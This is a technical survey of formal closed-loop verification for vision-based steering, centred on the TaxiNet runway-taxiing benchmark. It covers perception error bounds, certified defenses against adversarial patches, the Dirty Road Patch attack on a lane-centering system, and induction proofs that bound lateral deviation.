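# Closed-loop verification of camera-based steering: from bounds on perception to bounds on lateral deviation

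## The control loop and the runway taxiing problem

Closed-loop verification means proving mathematically, rather than through test drives, that a machine stays safe while its actions change what its sensors measure. In a typical case, software estimates a vehicle's position from a camera image and uses that estimate to steer. The vehicle then moves, which changes the next image. A proof should cover every run the vehicle could make under stated conditions and show that it never strays more than a given distance from the middle of its lane or runway.

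The camera makes closed-loop verification hard. A short set of equations describes how a slow wheeled vehicle moves, but the software that turns images into positions is a neural network, a very long formula whose coefficients come from training on examples. Although engineers can inspect every coefficient, nobody knows how to describe mathematically which images the real world might produce at a given position. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) start from this problem in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Much of the research therefore uses one example small enough to study closely, an aircraft taxiing along a runway centerline.

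### One turn of the loop

The state x is the set of numbers used to locate the vehicle. On a runway, two are enough: the cross-track error p, which is the sideways distance from the centerline, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the vehicle's direction and the centerline.

The image that the camera s produces depends on both the aircraft's state and the environment e. The environment includes light, cloud, shadows, tire marks and the distance the aircraft has already rolled, which changes where the painted dashes appear in the image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) likewise note that one position corresponds to many different images in their version of the system.

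The perception network h takes the image and returns an estimate of the state. The controller g turns the estimate into a steering command. The dynamics f, meaning the equations of motion, take the true state and the command and give the next state. One step of the loop, with k counting the steps, is then

x(k+1) = f( x(k), g( h( s( x(k), e ) ) ) )

The true state enters f both directly, because the aircraft moves from its actual position, and through the camera, because the steering depends on where the aircraft appears to be. Perception error is the difference between the actual and apparent positions.

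Cai and colleagues give the environment a separate value at every step and let it change freely between steps. This is safe, because a proof that covers every sequence of environments also covers the realistic ones, though it is pessimistic, since the sun's position barely changes between two images.

Of the four functions, f and g can each be written in one line, and h is large but explicit. Only s has no formula, so several of the methods replace the real camera with a generative image model during the proof.

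### The runway system

The runway taxiing problem comes from TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built to keep an aircraft on a centerline. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a much smaller version, and most later proofs use a system of that size. In the paper's setup, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on the right wing takes one picture a second.

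The original images are in color and measure 200 by 360 pixels. Julian and colleagues crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to grayscale, divide it into 128 squares and replace each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. They then shift its brightness so that the mean is always 0.5, which reduces the effect of lighting changes. Their network has only 32 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. They kept it this small partly so that verification software could handle it.

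Boeing's own network is different. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe it as having 24 layers and taking the full color image as input. Researchers call both networks TaxiNet, but a result about one is not evidence about the other.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give the equations of motion:

dp/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

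Here v is the speed, 5 m/s, L is the wheelbase, the 5 m between front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The first equation says that an aircraft pointing away from the centerline drifts away from it. According to the second, turning the wheels changes the heading. The controller is a proportional one, which steers harder the larger the error:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Papers usually write the law with plain p and θ, but the values that go in are the network's estimates.

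The law takes p in meters and θ in degrees and gives φ in degrees, so each meter of offset adds 0.74 degrees of steering. The code page of Katz, Corso and Strong, *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, also labels the network's training data in meters and degrees. A recent restatement in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists θ in radians. The gains make no sense with radians throughout, because an aircraft 5 m off the centerline would get a steering angle of −3.7 radians, more than half a turn of the wheels, instead of a gentle correction of −3.7 degrees.

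If the aircraft is 2 m off the centerline and parallel to it, and the estimate is perfect, the control law gives φ = −1.48°. Because v/L equals 1 per second, the heading turns by about 1.48° over the next second, and the aircraft moves about 6 cm toward the centerline. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is 1 m off on the other side, an error of 3 m, the steering angle becomes +0.74° and the aircraft moves 3 cm away from the centerline.

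Models differ in how often the steering changes. The earlier proofs assumed one command a second, during which the aircraft rolls 5 m. Akinwande and colleagues keep that rate but compute the motion in steps of 0.05 s, while ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues let the steering change continuously with the state. Strictly speaking, these are different systems, so a proof for one does not prove the same result for the others.

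Two properties are the usual targets:

1. The aircraft stays on the runway. The edges lie 10 m either side of the centerline, so |p| must stay below 10 m.
2. The aircraft moves toward the center of the runway.

The second is loosely worded. One way to make it precise is to compute the region where all runs end up and check that it is a narrow band around the centerline. The thresholds also vary. Păsăreanu and colleagues, working with Boeing's figures for a taxiway, allow 8 m of cross-track error and 35 degrees of heading error.

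### What testing found

Before anyone proved much about these systems, two groups attacked them in simulation. Both studies date from 2020.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's own network with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes from a formal description, runs them in a simulator and scores each run. Boeing did not say which images it had used to train the network, so the testers did not know which conditions the training might have missed. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline at all times. Many test runs began up to 8 m away, so the testers relaxed the requirement: the plane had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. They varied the starting position and angle, the cloud type, the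 rain and the time of day.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the scores against each condition suggested causes. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off near 1,450 m, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons it performed erratically, even though the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

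When they also reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement. The controller was sound, and the network's errors accounted for all the failures they had found.

Retraining helped, though not enough:

| Version of Boeing's network | Met the relaxed 1.5 m requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly sampled scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
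| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing but still typically strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. Adding crossing images to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but they note that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service.

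Julian and colleagues studied the small network with a slightly different steering law, and their initial results looked far better. They ran 400 simulations under four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m from the centerline and up to 20 degrees off in heading. After 20 seconds, every aircraft was within about 1 m of the centerline.

They then used adaptive stress testing to search for failures, defined as going more than 10 m from the centerline. In this method, a reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances and is rewarded when the vehicle fails, with a higher reward for likelier disturbances. Here a disturbance was a change to the 128 pixels, each by no more than a limit δ on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching over 128 pixels at every second would have been impractical, so the algorithm chose only the size of the disturbance and the direction in which to push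 the steering. A separate program, Marabou, then calculated which pixel changes within that limit would shift the steering most.

With δ at 0.02 the aircraft never got beyond 5 m, and at 0.027 the search still found no failure. At 0.028, about 7 gray levels out of 255, it found a failure that took 26 steps. At 0.040 a failure took only 11 steps, and pushing the same way every time was enough to cause it. At 0.035 a constant push does not take the aircraft off the taxiway, but the search found a sequence that does, by steering it one way and then hard back the other. When the algorithm could choose among six disturbances instead of two, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centerline until it ran off the edge.

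These failures occurred because the aircraft crossed the centerline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the pixel changes had a much larger effect on the steering. In replays of the disturbances from other starting points along the taxiway, the runs that crossed between dashes also reached the edge, and the others stayed on the taxiway.

### Why a clean test record is not a proof

The best evidence on this point comes from Julian and colleagues, who replaced Marabou with random search as a comparison. At each step they drew 5,000 random pixel disturbances and used the one that changed the steering most. With the disturbance limit δ at 0.035, the aircraft's lateral deviation never exceeded 5 m. That test alone would have suggested a comfortable margin, but at the same limit, disturbances found with Marabou drove the aircraft off the runway in 21 steps.

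The 400 clean runs do not rule out a failure probability of 0.7% per run, since all 400 would then still succeed about 6% of the time. Sampling can support a claim about probability if we specify how the samples are drawn. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for such claims, needed 381 samples on the runway system to estimate a distribution to within 0.1 at 99.9% confidence. With random noise on every pixel and a start 5 m off the centerline, the aircraft could not get within 1 m of it after 100 m with at least 90% likelihood. This result applies to one kind of noise and one starting point, and does not bound the effect of the worst-case noise.

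Sampling works better when the search space is small. On a different benchmark, in which a car brakes for an obstacle, Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failing runs by uniformly sampling the starting state and a few inputs that represent the surroundings. But they use sampling only to find failures, and they still need a proof for the cases where it finds none.

### What a proof has to compute

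Verification centers on the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given time, given its starting states and every allowed image. Cai and colleagues define the system as safe up to some final time if the reachable set at every step until then stays out of the unsafe region, here |p| ≥ 10 m. If it does, no run can fail within that time.

Researchers usually cannot compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays on the runway, so does the aircraft. If it crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may never be able to reach the states beyond the edge. A sketch by Cai and colleagues shows how fast the excess can grow. The true set is a curved triangle, which an older method encloses in a rectangle and then expands to whole squares of a grid. After two steps,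 the method marks all nine squares as reachable, although the true set would fill fewer than three.

A reachable set computed step by step covers only the period for which it was computed. A guarantee without a time limit requires an invariant set, a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. The check covers only one step. From every state in the set, and for every allowed image, the next state must also be in the set. In continuous time, the states between steps must be in the set too. If an invariant set contains the starting states and stays clear of the runway's edges, the first property holds for all time.

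The runway itself cannot serve as the invariant set. An aircraft 9.9 m from the centerline and pointing 10 degrees outward drifts at 0.87 m/s and crosses the edge in just over a tenth of a second, before the steering can turn it. A usable invariant set must restrict heading according to lateral position, so that near the edge it contains only inward headings.

Both kinds of computation use a neural network verifier to determine what the network can output over a whole range of inputs. The verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and returns a proof or a counterexample unless it reaches the time limit first. The leading tools compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller ones and repeat. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition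 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One group of 60 problems comes from the runway system, with the network joined to a generator of runway images so that the combined network has only four inputs.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organizers counted 94 cases in which the fourth-placed tool gave an incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and one such case for α,β-CROWN.

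### One output and a whole trajectory

For images, verifiers usually check local robustness. In Julian and colleagues' formulation, this means that if every pixel changes by less than δ, the output changes by less than ε. A verifier can often prove this for a given image, but such proofs alone, however many images they cover, do not show that a taxi run is safe.

A bound on each output does not by itself bound the lateral deviation, because the loop passes the effect of each error on to the next step. The same bound permits three patterns of error with different effects. If the 3 m error in the worked example happens once, the aircraft ends that second about 10 cm further out than it should be, and the controller corrects this with the next good image. If the same error occurs in every image, the aircraft settles 3 m off the centerline, since the controller stops steering when the estimated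 offset is zero. An error that changes sign in time with the aircraft's own swing can be worse than a constant one of the same size, as the stress tests at 0.035 showed.

Conversely, a network may break its output bound on some images and still steer safely, if those images come up only where there is room to recover. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) point out that many perception errors never cause the system to fail, and that the same error can be harmless for a robot standing still and catastrophic for a fast drone.

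So we cannot tell from ε how much disturbance the aircraft tolerates. In the stress tests, failures first appeared between δ = 0.027 and δ = 0.028, although the largest possible change to any single steering command barely grows over that interval. The search found the difference only by running the loop for 26 consecutive images.

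## What a certificate for one camera frame guarantees

A frame certificate extends the local robustness check to any stated set of changes to an image. It proves that the perception output for that image stays within a given range under every change in that set. For one runway image, it might prove that the estimated cross-track error stays between 0.4 m and 1.1 m.

Most certificates allow one of two sets of changes. Either every pixel may change by at most a small limit δ, as in the stress tests, or the pixels inside one small region may take any value while the rest stay fixed. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) calls the second case a patch attack. The limit δ suits sensor noise and faint digital tampering, and the patch suits stickers and stains.

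### Small changes to every pixel

Computing a ReLU network's exact tolerance to pixel changes is very slow. Reluplex, an exact verifier, can need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gives up exactness for speed and handles networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN produces two linear functions of the pixels, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it.

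The method first finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that can enter each ReLU. If l is at least zero, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Only a unit whose range straddles zero needs an approximation, which bounds the output between two lines. The upper line runs from zero at input l to u at input u. The lower line equals the input if u is at least as large as |l|, and zero otherwise.

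CROWN then works backward from the output. For the upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. It repeats this layer by layer until both bounds depend only on the pixels.

Take an invented network that reads two pixels and returns a cross-track error in meters:

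z₁ = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9

z₂ = 10x₁ − 10x₂ + 1

estimate = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Both pixels are 0.5, so z₁ and z₂ are both 1 and the estimate is 0 m. Now let each pixel change by up to δ = 0.1. Each of z₁ and z₂ can then lie anywhere from −1 to 3, so both units straddle zero. Their upper line is ¾(z + 1) and their lower line is z. Substituting gives

upper function: ¾(z₁ + 1) − z₂ = −2.5x₁ + 17.5x₂ − 7

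lower function: z₁ − ¾(z₂ + 1) = 2.5x₁ + 17.5x₂ − 10.5

The largest value of a linear function over such a range is its value at the original image plus δ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For the upper function, that is 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. Similarly, the smallest value of the lower function is −2.5, so the certificate is the interval from −2.5 m to 2.5 m.

The true range is −2 m to 2 m. A cruder method, which carries forward only each unit's smallest and largest output, gives −3 m to 3 m because it allows one unit to output 3 while the other outputs 0, which no pair of pixel values can produce. If we split the problem into the cases x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 and bound each separately, CROWN gives exactly −2 m to 2 m.

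Keeping the linear functions also helps the closed-loop analysis. Everett, Habibi and How (2021) point out in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that applying both extreme outputs at every state makes the reachable set needlessly large, since the network would not produce both at every state.

For bigger networks, the certified limits can be tiny. On a seven-layer classifier of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues certified an average limit of 0.00169, less than half a gray level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network may tolerate larger changes, since CROWN's limit is conservative.

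### Patches of arbitrary content

A sticker can change the pixels under it from black to white, so a small δ does not cover the change. If the network is tiny, a verifier can still check every position the sticker could take. A patch of 2 by 2 squares fits into the runway network's 8-by-16 input in 105 positions. For each position, the verifier lets those four squares take any value from 0 to 1 and bounds the network's output. The certificate is the widest of the 105 output ranges.

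Even then, the proof has to include the preprocessing. That step resets the mean brightness, so a patch that turns four black squares white also darkens all the other squares by about 0.03.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* presented the first certified defense of this kind, which trained networks with the cruder interval method. That approach scaled badly, and most later defenses run an ordinary network on several partly hidden copies of the image and determine which copies a patch could have touched.

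Masking defenses use a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it lies. In an image 224 pixels wide, any patch up to 32 pixels wide will be hidden by at least one of six vertical strips that are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scheme that certifies a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

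If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it produces the same image as it would have without the patch, so the label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding the covering mask changes that label. The defense therefore returns the label that stays the same under every second mask.

Smoothing defenses show the classifier one narrow band of the image at a time and take a majority vote. If the bands are 19 pixels wide and one starts at every column, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of them. The patch can switch each of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so it cannot change the result if the lead is more than 100 votes.

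Smoothing defenses lose accuracy because each vote uses only a small part of the image. With patches covering 2% of the image, Zhou and colleagues measured 71.4% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for one such defense on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get both a correct label and a certificate, so no patch of the stated size can push accuracy on that test set below it. In the same comparison, the masking defense of *PatchCURE* (2023) reached 81.4% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy.

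A vehicle may receive an image that has already been attacked, so it needs certificates that also work on such images. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking defenses can never certify an image on which a patch has already changed the classifier's label, if the clean version was certifiable. Masking the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the unmasked image, so the certification test fails. Their own method adds further masks and certifies 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet images when the patch covers 0.5% of the image. It may be too slow for driving, since certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

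A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as road or lane line. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) certifies these labels one pixel at a time. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes at least five copies, with each column visible in exactly one copy. A second network fills in the hidden parts, the segmentation network labels each completed copy, and each pixel gets the label that most copies give it. A patch overlaps at most two columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If there are five copies and all give a pixel the same label, at least three will still give that label wherever a patch of this width is placed.

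The argument also applies to a received image that has already been attacked. The clean image differs from it only inside the patch, so every certified pixel in the received image has the label it would have had without the attack.

On ADE20K, a set of varied everyday scenes, Yatsura and colleagues certified the correct label for 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. The voting also cut the overlap between predicted and true regions, the usual measure of segmentation quality, from 53% to 25%. Their alternative keeps the original output and raises an alarm when the copies disagree. With a 1% patch, it certified 63% of pixels but raised false alarms on about 20% of the correctly labeled ones. Thin objects, which would include a distant lane line, fare worst because a patch can cover them completely.

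For a network that outputs a number, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the median output. A few extreme outputs can shift the median far less than they can shift an average. If an attacker's change is half as large as the noise level, the attacked median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs on the unattacked noisy copies. These percentiles are estimated from samples, so the interval holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

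Chiang and colleagues applied this to the corners of the boxes that an object detector draws. They measured the size of an image change as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and the certificate in one of their examples covers changes up to 0.36. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.0, so the certificate does not cover a patch whose pixels can take any value. A search of arXiv for patch certificates on regression outputs returned only defenses for image classifiers.

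### From a certified lane mask to a position

A certified lane mask gives only pixel labels, so the position needed for steering has to be computed from them using simple geometry. If the road is flat and straight, with a single line down the center of the vehicle's path, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel spans 1 cm across the road at 10 m ahead and 2 cm at 20 m.

1. Pick the image rows that show the road at 10 m and 20 m.
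2. In each row, find every place where the line could be. Certified line pixels belong to the line, certified background pixels do not, and uncertified pixels could be either.
3. Convert both ranges to meters. Let q be the sideways distance from the centerline to the point straight ahead of the vehicle. For small angles, q = p + dθ at a distance d.
4. Solve for the two errors, which gives p = 2q₁₀ − q₂₀ and θ = (q₂₀ − q₁₀)/10, and insert the worst combinations.

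If the line's position is known to within 5 pixels in the near row and 10 pixels in the far row, q₁₀ is known to within 0.05 m and q₂₀ to within 0.20 m. Cross-track error is therefore known to within 0.30 m and heading error to within 1.4 degrees.

Suppose that a patch could hide the line in the far row and leave 60 uncertified pixels on either side. The intervals would grow to ±1.3 m for p and ±7.2 degrees for θ. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a typical car leaves a US highway lane after drifting 0.735 m from the center, so ±1.3 m is too wide to guarantee that the car is in its lane. The near row still fixes p + 10θ to within 5 cm, however, and a proof that keeps this relation can exclude most of the box formed by the two intervals.

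When a whole row is uncertified, the line could be anywhere in the picture. An attacker might also leave the real line alone and create a second one among the uncertified pixels. Yatsura and colleagues give no useful bound on such false detections. The software that fits a curve to the mask could follow the wrong line, so the proof has to cover that software too. Many lane networks also use information from earlier frames, which a single-frame certificate does not cover unless it treats that information as another uncertain input.

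### Stability, accuracy and coverage

Readers easily take a frame certificate for more than it is. There are three separate claims:

- **Stability.** For every allowed change to this image, the output stays within a stated range.
- **Accuracy.** The output for this image lies within a stated distance of the vehicle's true position.
- **Coverage.** The accuracy bound holds for every image the vehicle could meet.

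A certificate shows only that the network's output is stable when the image is perturbed, not that it is accurate. A network that returned "0 m from the centerline" for every picture would have a certified interval of zero width against any attack, but it would never steer the aircraft, and its error would equal the aircraft's full offset.

Certified labels have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that the classifier labels the clean image correctly, and they warn that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label when it does not. Certified accuracy can leave out such cases on a test set, where the true labels are known, but a moving vehicle has no true labels to check against.

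Accuracy therefore needs separate evidence. For example, *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes CROWN bounds for the runway network and then widens them by a separately assumed limit on the estimator's error. If the network's estimate is off by at most 0.5 m on an image, and the certificate guarantees that allowed changes to the image shift the estimate by at most 0.3 m, the error is at most 0.8 m for every allowed change that doesn't alter the aircraft's position.

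Covering every possible 8-by-16 picture with certified images would take about 10^160 blocks with δ = 0.028. Real runway pictures fill only a minute part of that space, but without a formula for the camera we cannot tell which part. A certificate for a picture taken in the morning would not have covered the aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted Boeing's network on clear afternoons, because the shadow is neither a faint change to every pixel nor a small patch.

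### Road attacks and lateral deviation

The Dirty Road Patch attack by Sato and colleagues shows how much the result for a single frame can differ from the result for a whole drive. It targets the lane-centering function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. The attacker covers part of the road with a printed sheet that looks like a dirty repair. Its pattern is gray and darker than the lane lines, with the real lines redrawn on top.

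OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so even a large perception error on one frame moves the car at most 0.3 mm sideways at 72 km/h before the next frame arrives. The patch therefore has to fool a sequence of frames, and each frame depends on how far the car has already drifted. To account for this, Sato and colleagues simulated the drift while optimizing the patch and redrew the later camera frames to match.

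They tested the attack on 40 recorded driving clips, trying to push the car once to the left and once to the right in each. The sheets were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. The attack succeeded if it moved the car at least 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds, which they take as a driver's average reaction time. It succeeded in 97.5% of cases with the faintest patterns and in all cases with the two stronger settings, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

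An attack optimized for a single frame succeeded less often than the full attack. With a 36 m sheet, the single-frame version succeeded in 50% of cases and the full version in 100%. With a 12 m sheet, the success rates were 0% and 66%.

In a simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. A real Toyota Camry hit cardboard boxes in all 10 runs, but the researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. They checked the printed pattern separately, on a model road at 1:12 scale.

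Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, asked whether the usual accuracy score predicts how far a car will drift. That score is the share of points on the detected line that lie within 20 pixels of the true one. It gives errors near the car the same weight as errors far ahead, although the near ones matter more for steering.

Their alternative is the largest lateral deviation during one second of simulated closed-loop driving. They labeled 100 one-second highway-speed scenes and ran four lane detectors on them, with and without a version of the road patch:

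| Detector | Accuracy, clean | Deviation, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

Under attack, SCNN is the most accurate detector, but PolyLaneNet keeps the car closest to the center despite being nine points less accurate. Without an attack, PolyLaneNet is by far the least accurate, and its deviation is about average.

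Across the clean scenes, accuracy and deviation had correlations between −0.57 and −0.65, depending on the detector. High accuracy is good and high deviation is bad, so if Sato and Chen used the values as tabulated, these negative correlations mean that the two measures broadly agree, although Sato and Chen interpret them as a conflict. The attacked scenes support their case better, because the correlations there ran from −0.27 to 0.08 and two of the four were not statistically significant, so accuracy was little help in predicting where the car would go.

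A score based on a single frame can still be informative if it includes the vehicle's motion. Sato and Chen also tried a measure in which a simulated car steers by one frame's detected lane for one step, then follows the true lane center for the next few. Its correlation with the closed-loop deviation under attack was at least 0.93 for every detector. The share of certified pixels has the same defect as the accuracy score, since it gives a pixel of sky as much weight as a pixel of lane line.

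As of early December 2026, three arXiv searches on certified patch defenses returned none that had been tested in a closed driving loop. Such a test may well exist, since the searches were not specific to driving and did not cover the wider web or the news. The closest work they returned, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), uses the dirty road patch as its case study but relies on uncertainty estimates rather than certificates.

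The dirty road patch would be hard to certify against because of its size alone. Suppose the camera is 1.2 m above the road, has the focal length assumed earlier, and produces images of 1,200 by 900 pixels. A 36 m patch starting 7 m ahead then covers about 6% of the image, and more as the car approaches. Its near edge is about 770 pixels wide. The column scheme of Yatsura and colleagues needs at least five columns as wide as the patch, but the image is too narrow to fit even two.

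## From bounded perception error to bounded lateral deviation

A perception error bound limits how far each estimate can be from the true value. It also limits lateral deviation if errors within the bound can never take the vehicle to a state where the bound no longer holds.

### The induction argument

The proof needs a set of states that meets four conditions:

1. The vehicle starts in the set.
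2. At every state in the set, and for every image the camera could produce there, the estimate lies within the error bound.
3. From every state in the set, and for every estimate within the bound, the next state is also in the set.
4. Every state in the set is safe, for example because it lies on the runway.

If the vehicle is in the set at step k, its estimate is within the bound, so it is still in the set at step k + 1. Since it starts in the set, it stays there at every later step and is never unsafe.

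The argument uses no probabilities and holds regardless of what causes the errors or whether successive errors are similar. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the network's output as the true value plus an error, so that a proof can bound the error without modeling the camera. They add that the size of the error often depends on the state, as when images blur at high speed. The induction still works if the bound is tighter at some states than at others.

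A toy vehicle shows why each condition matters. It drives on a road that extends 2 m either side of the centerline, and at each step it moves sideways by half its estimated offset. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 m, the next offset is at most half the present one plus 0.5 m. A vehicle within 1 m of the centerline therefore stays within 1 m. Each row of the table changes one thing:

| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
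|---|---|---|
| The vehicle starts outside the set | It starts at 1.5 m, where the network returns −3 m | It moves to 3 m, off the road |
| The error bound fails in part of the set | Beyond 0.8 m, the network returns −3 m | An allowed error takes the vehicle from 0.8 m to 0.9 m, and the next image sends it to 2.4 m |
| An allowed error leads out of the set | The vehicle moves by 1.8 times its estimated offset | Two errors of opposite sign take it from 0 to 1.8 m and then to −3.24 m |
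| The set extends beyond the safe region | The road extends only 0.9 m either side | A constant error of −1 m takes the vehicle off the road in four steps |
| The equations of motion are wrong | Wind adds 0.2 m at every step | With a constant error of −1 m, the vehicle settles at 1.4 m, outside the set |

The error bound is hard to establish near the edge of the runway. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) rendered a simulator image at each point of a grid of runway states and compared the network's estimates with the true values. The errors were unusually large where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outward, because the camera then sees only a small part of the runway. The aircraft also has the least room for error in these states. A test set made up mostly of images from near the centerline would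 miss these large errors and give too small a bound.

### How much deviation an error causes

On the runway, we can work out the effect of an error by hand if the angles are small. With p in meters and θ in degrees, a speed of 5 m/s gives a sideways speed of 5 × π/180 = 0.0873 m/s per degree of heading. Let e_p and e_θ be the errors in the two estimates. The equations of motion become

p' = 0.0873θ

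θ' = −0.74(p + e_p) − 0.44(θ + e_θ)

where a prime means the rate of change. Combining them gives

p'' = −0.0646p − 0.44p' − 0.0646(e_p + 0.59e_θ)

The factor 0.59 is the ratio of the two steering gains, 0.44/0.74. If the errors are constant, the aircraft settles at p = −(e_p + 0.59e_θ), where p' and p'' are both zero. A constant cross-track error of 1 m therefore shifts the aircraft by 1 m, and a constant heading error of 1 degree shifts it by 0.59 m.

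An error that varies over time can do slightly more. After a brief error, the aircraft drifts to one side, reaches its largest offset about 4 seconds later and returns. It crosses the centerline only after 24.7 seconds, when hardly any of the disturbance is left. The worst error therefore keeps one sign for the most recent 24.7 seconds and has the opposite sign in the 24.7 seconds before that. Adding up the effects of all such intervals multiplies the constant-error result by

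(1 + q)/(1 − q), where q = exp(−π × 0.22/0.127) = 0.004

The factor is about 1.01. Here 0.22 is half the coefficient of p', and 0.127 is √(0.0646 − 0.22²), the frequency at which the aircraft swings.

If the estimates are always within 1 m and 2 degrees of the truth, an aircraft that starts on the centerline and parallel to it stays within 1.01 × (1 + 0.59 × 2) = 2.2 m of it. The same method shows its heading stays within 5.2 degrees of the centerline's direction. At these angles, the small-angle approximation changes the rates by less than 0.5%, although a strict proof would need set-based computation with the original equations.

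All the states the aircraft can reach in this way form an invariant set. Doubling this set gives another invariant set for the same errors, because the equations are linear. The larger set extends to 4.4 m and 10.3 degrees, and the aircraft may start anywhere inside it. The set excludes some combinations of offset and heading within those limits, such as 4.4 m out and pointing outward, because the aircraft would soon drift past 4.4 m.

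A deviation of 2.2 m is well inside the runway's 10 m limit but exceeds the 1.5 m that Boeing required of its own system. A tighter analysis could not reduce the figure to 1.5 m, because constant errors of 1 m and 2 degrees actually put this aircraft 2.19 m off the centerline.

The factor of 1.01 is consistent with the stress tests, even though alternating pushes had a larger effect than a constant one in those tests. The limit there applied to the pixels. Their effect on the steering varied along the runway, so the size of the error depended on the aircraft's path.

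Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, analyzed the loop without the small-angle approximation. Their steering law is the same, but with angles in radians its gains are 0.013 and 0.44 (0.013 radians is 0.74 degrees). For every point on a grid of states, they calculated whether some sequence of errors could take the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

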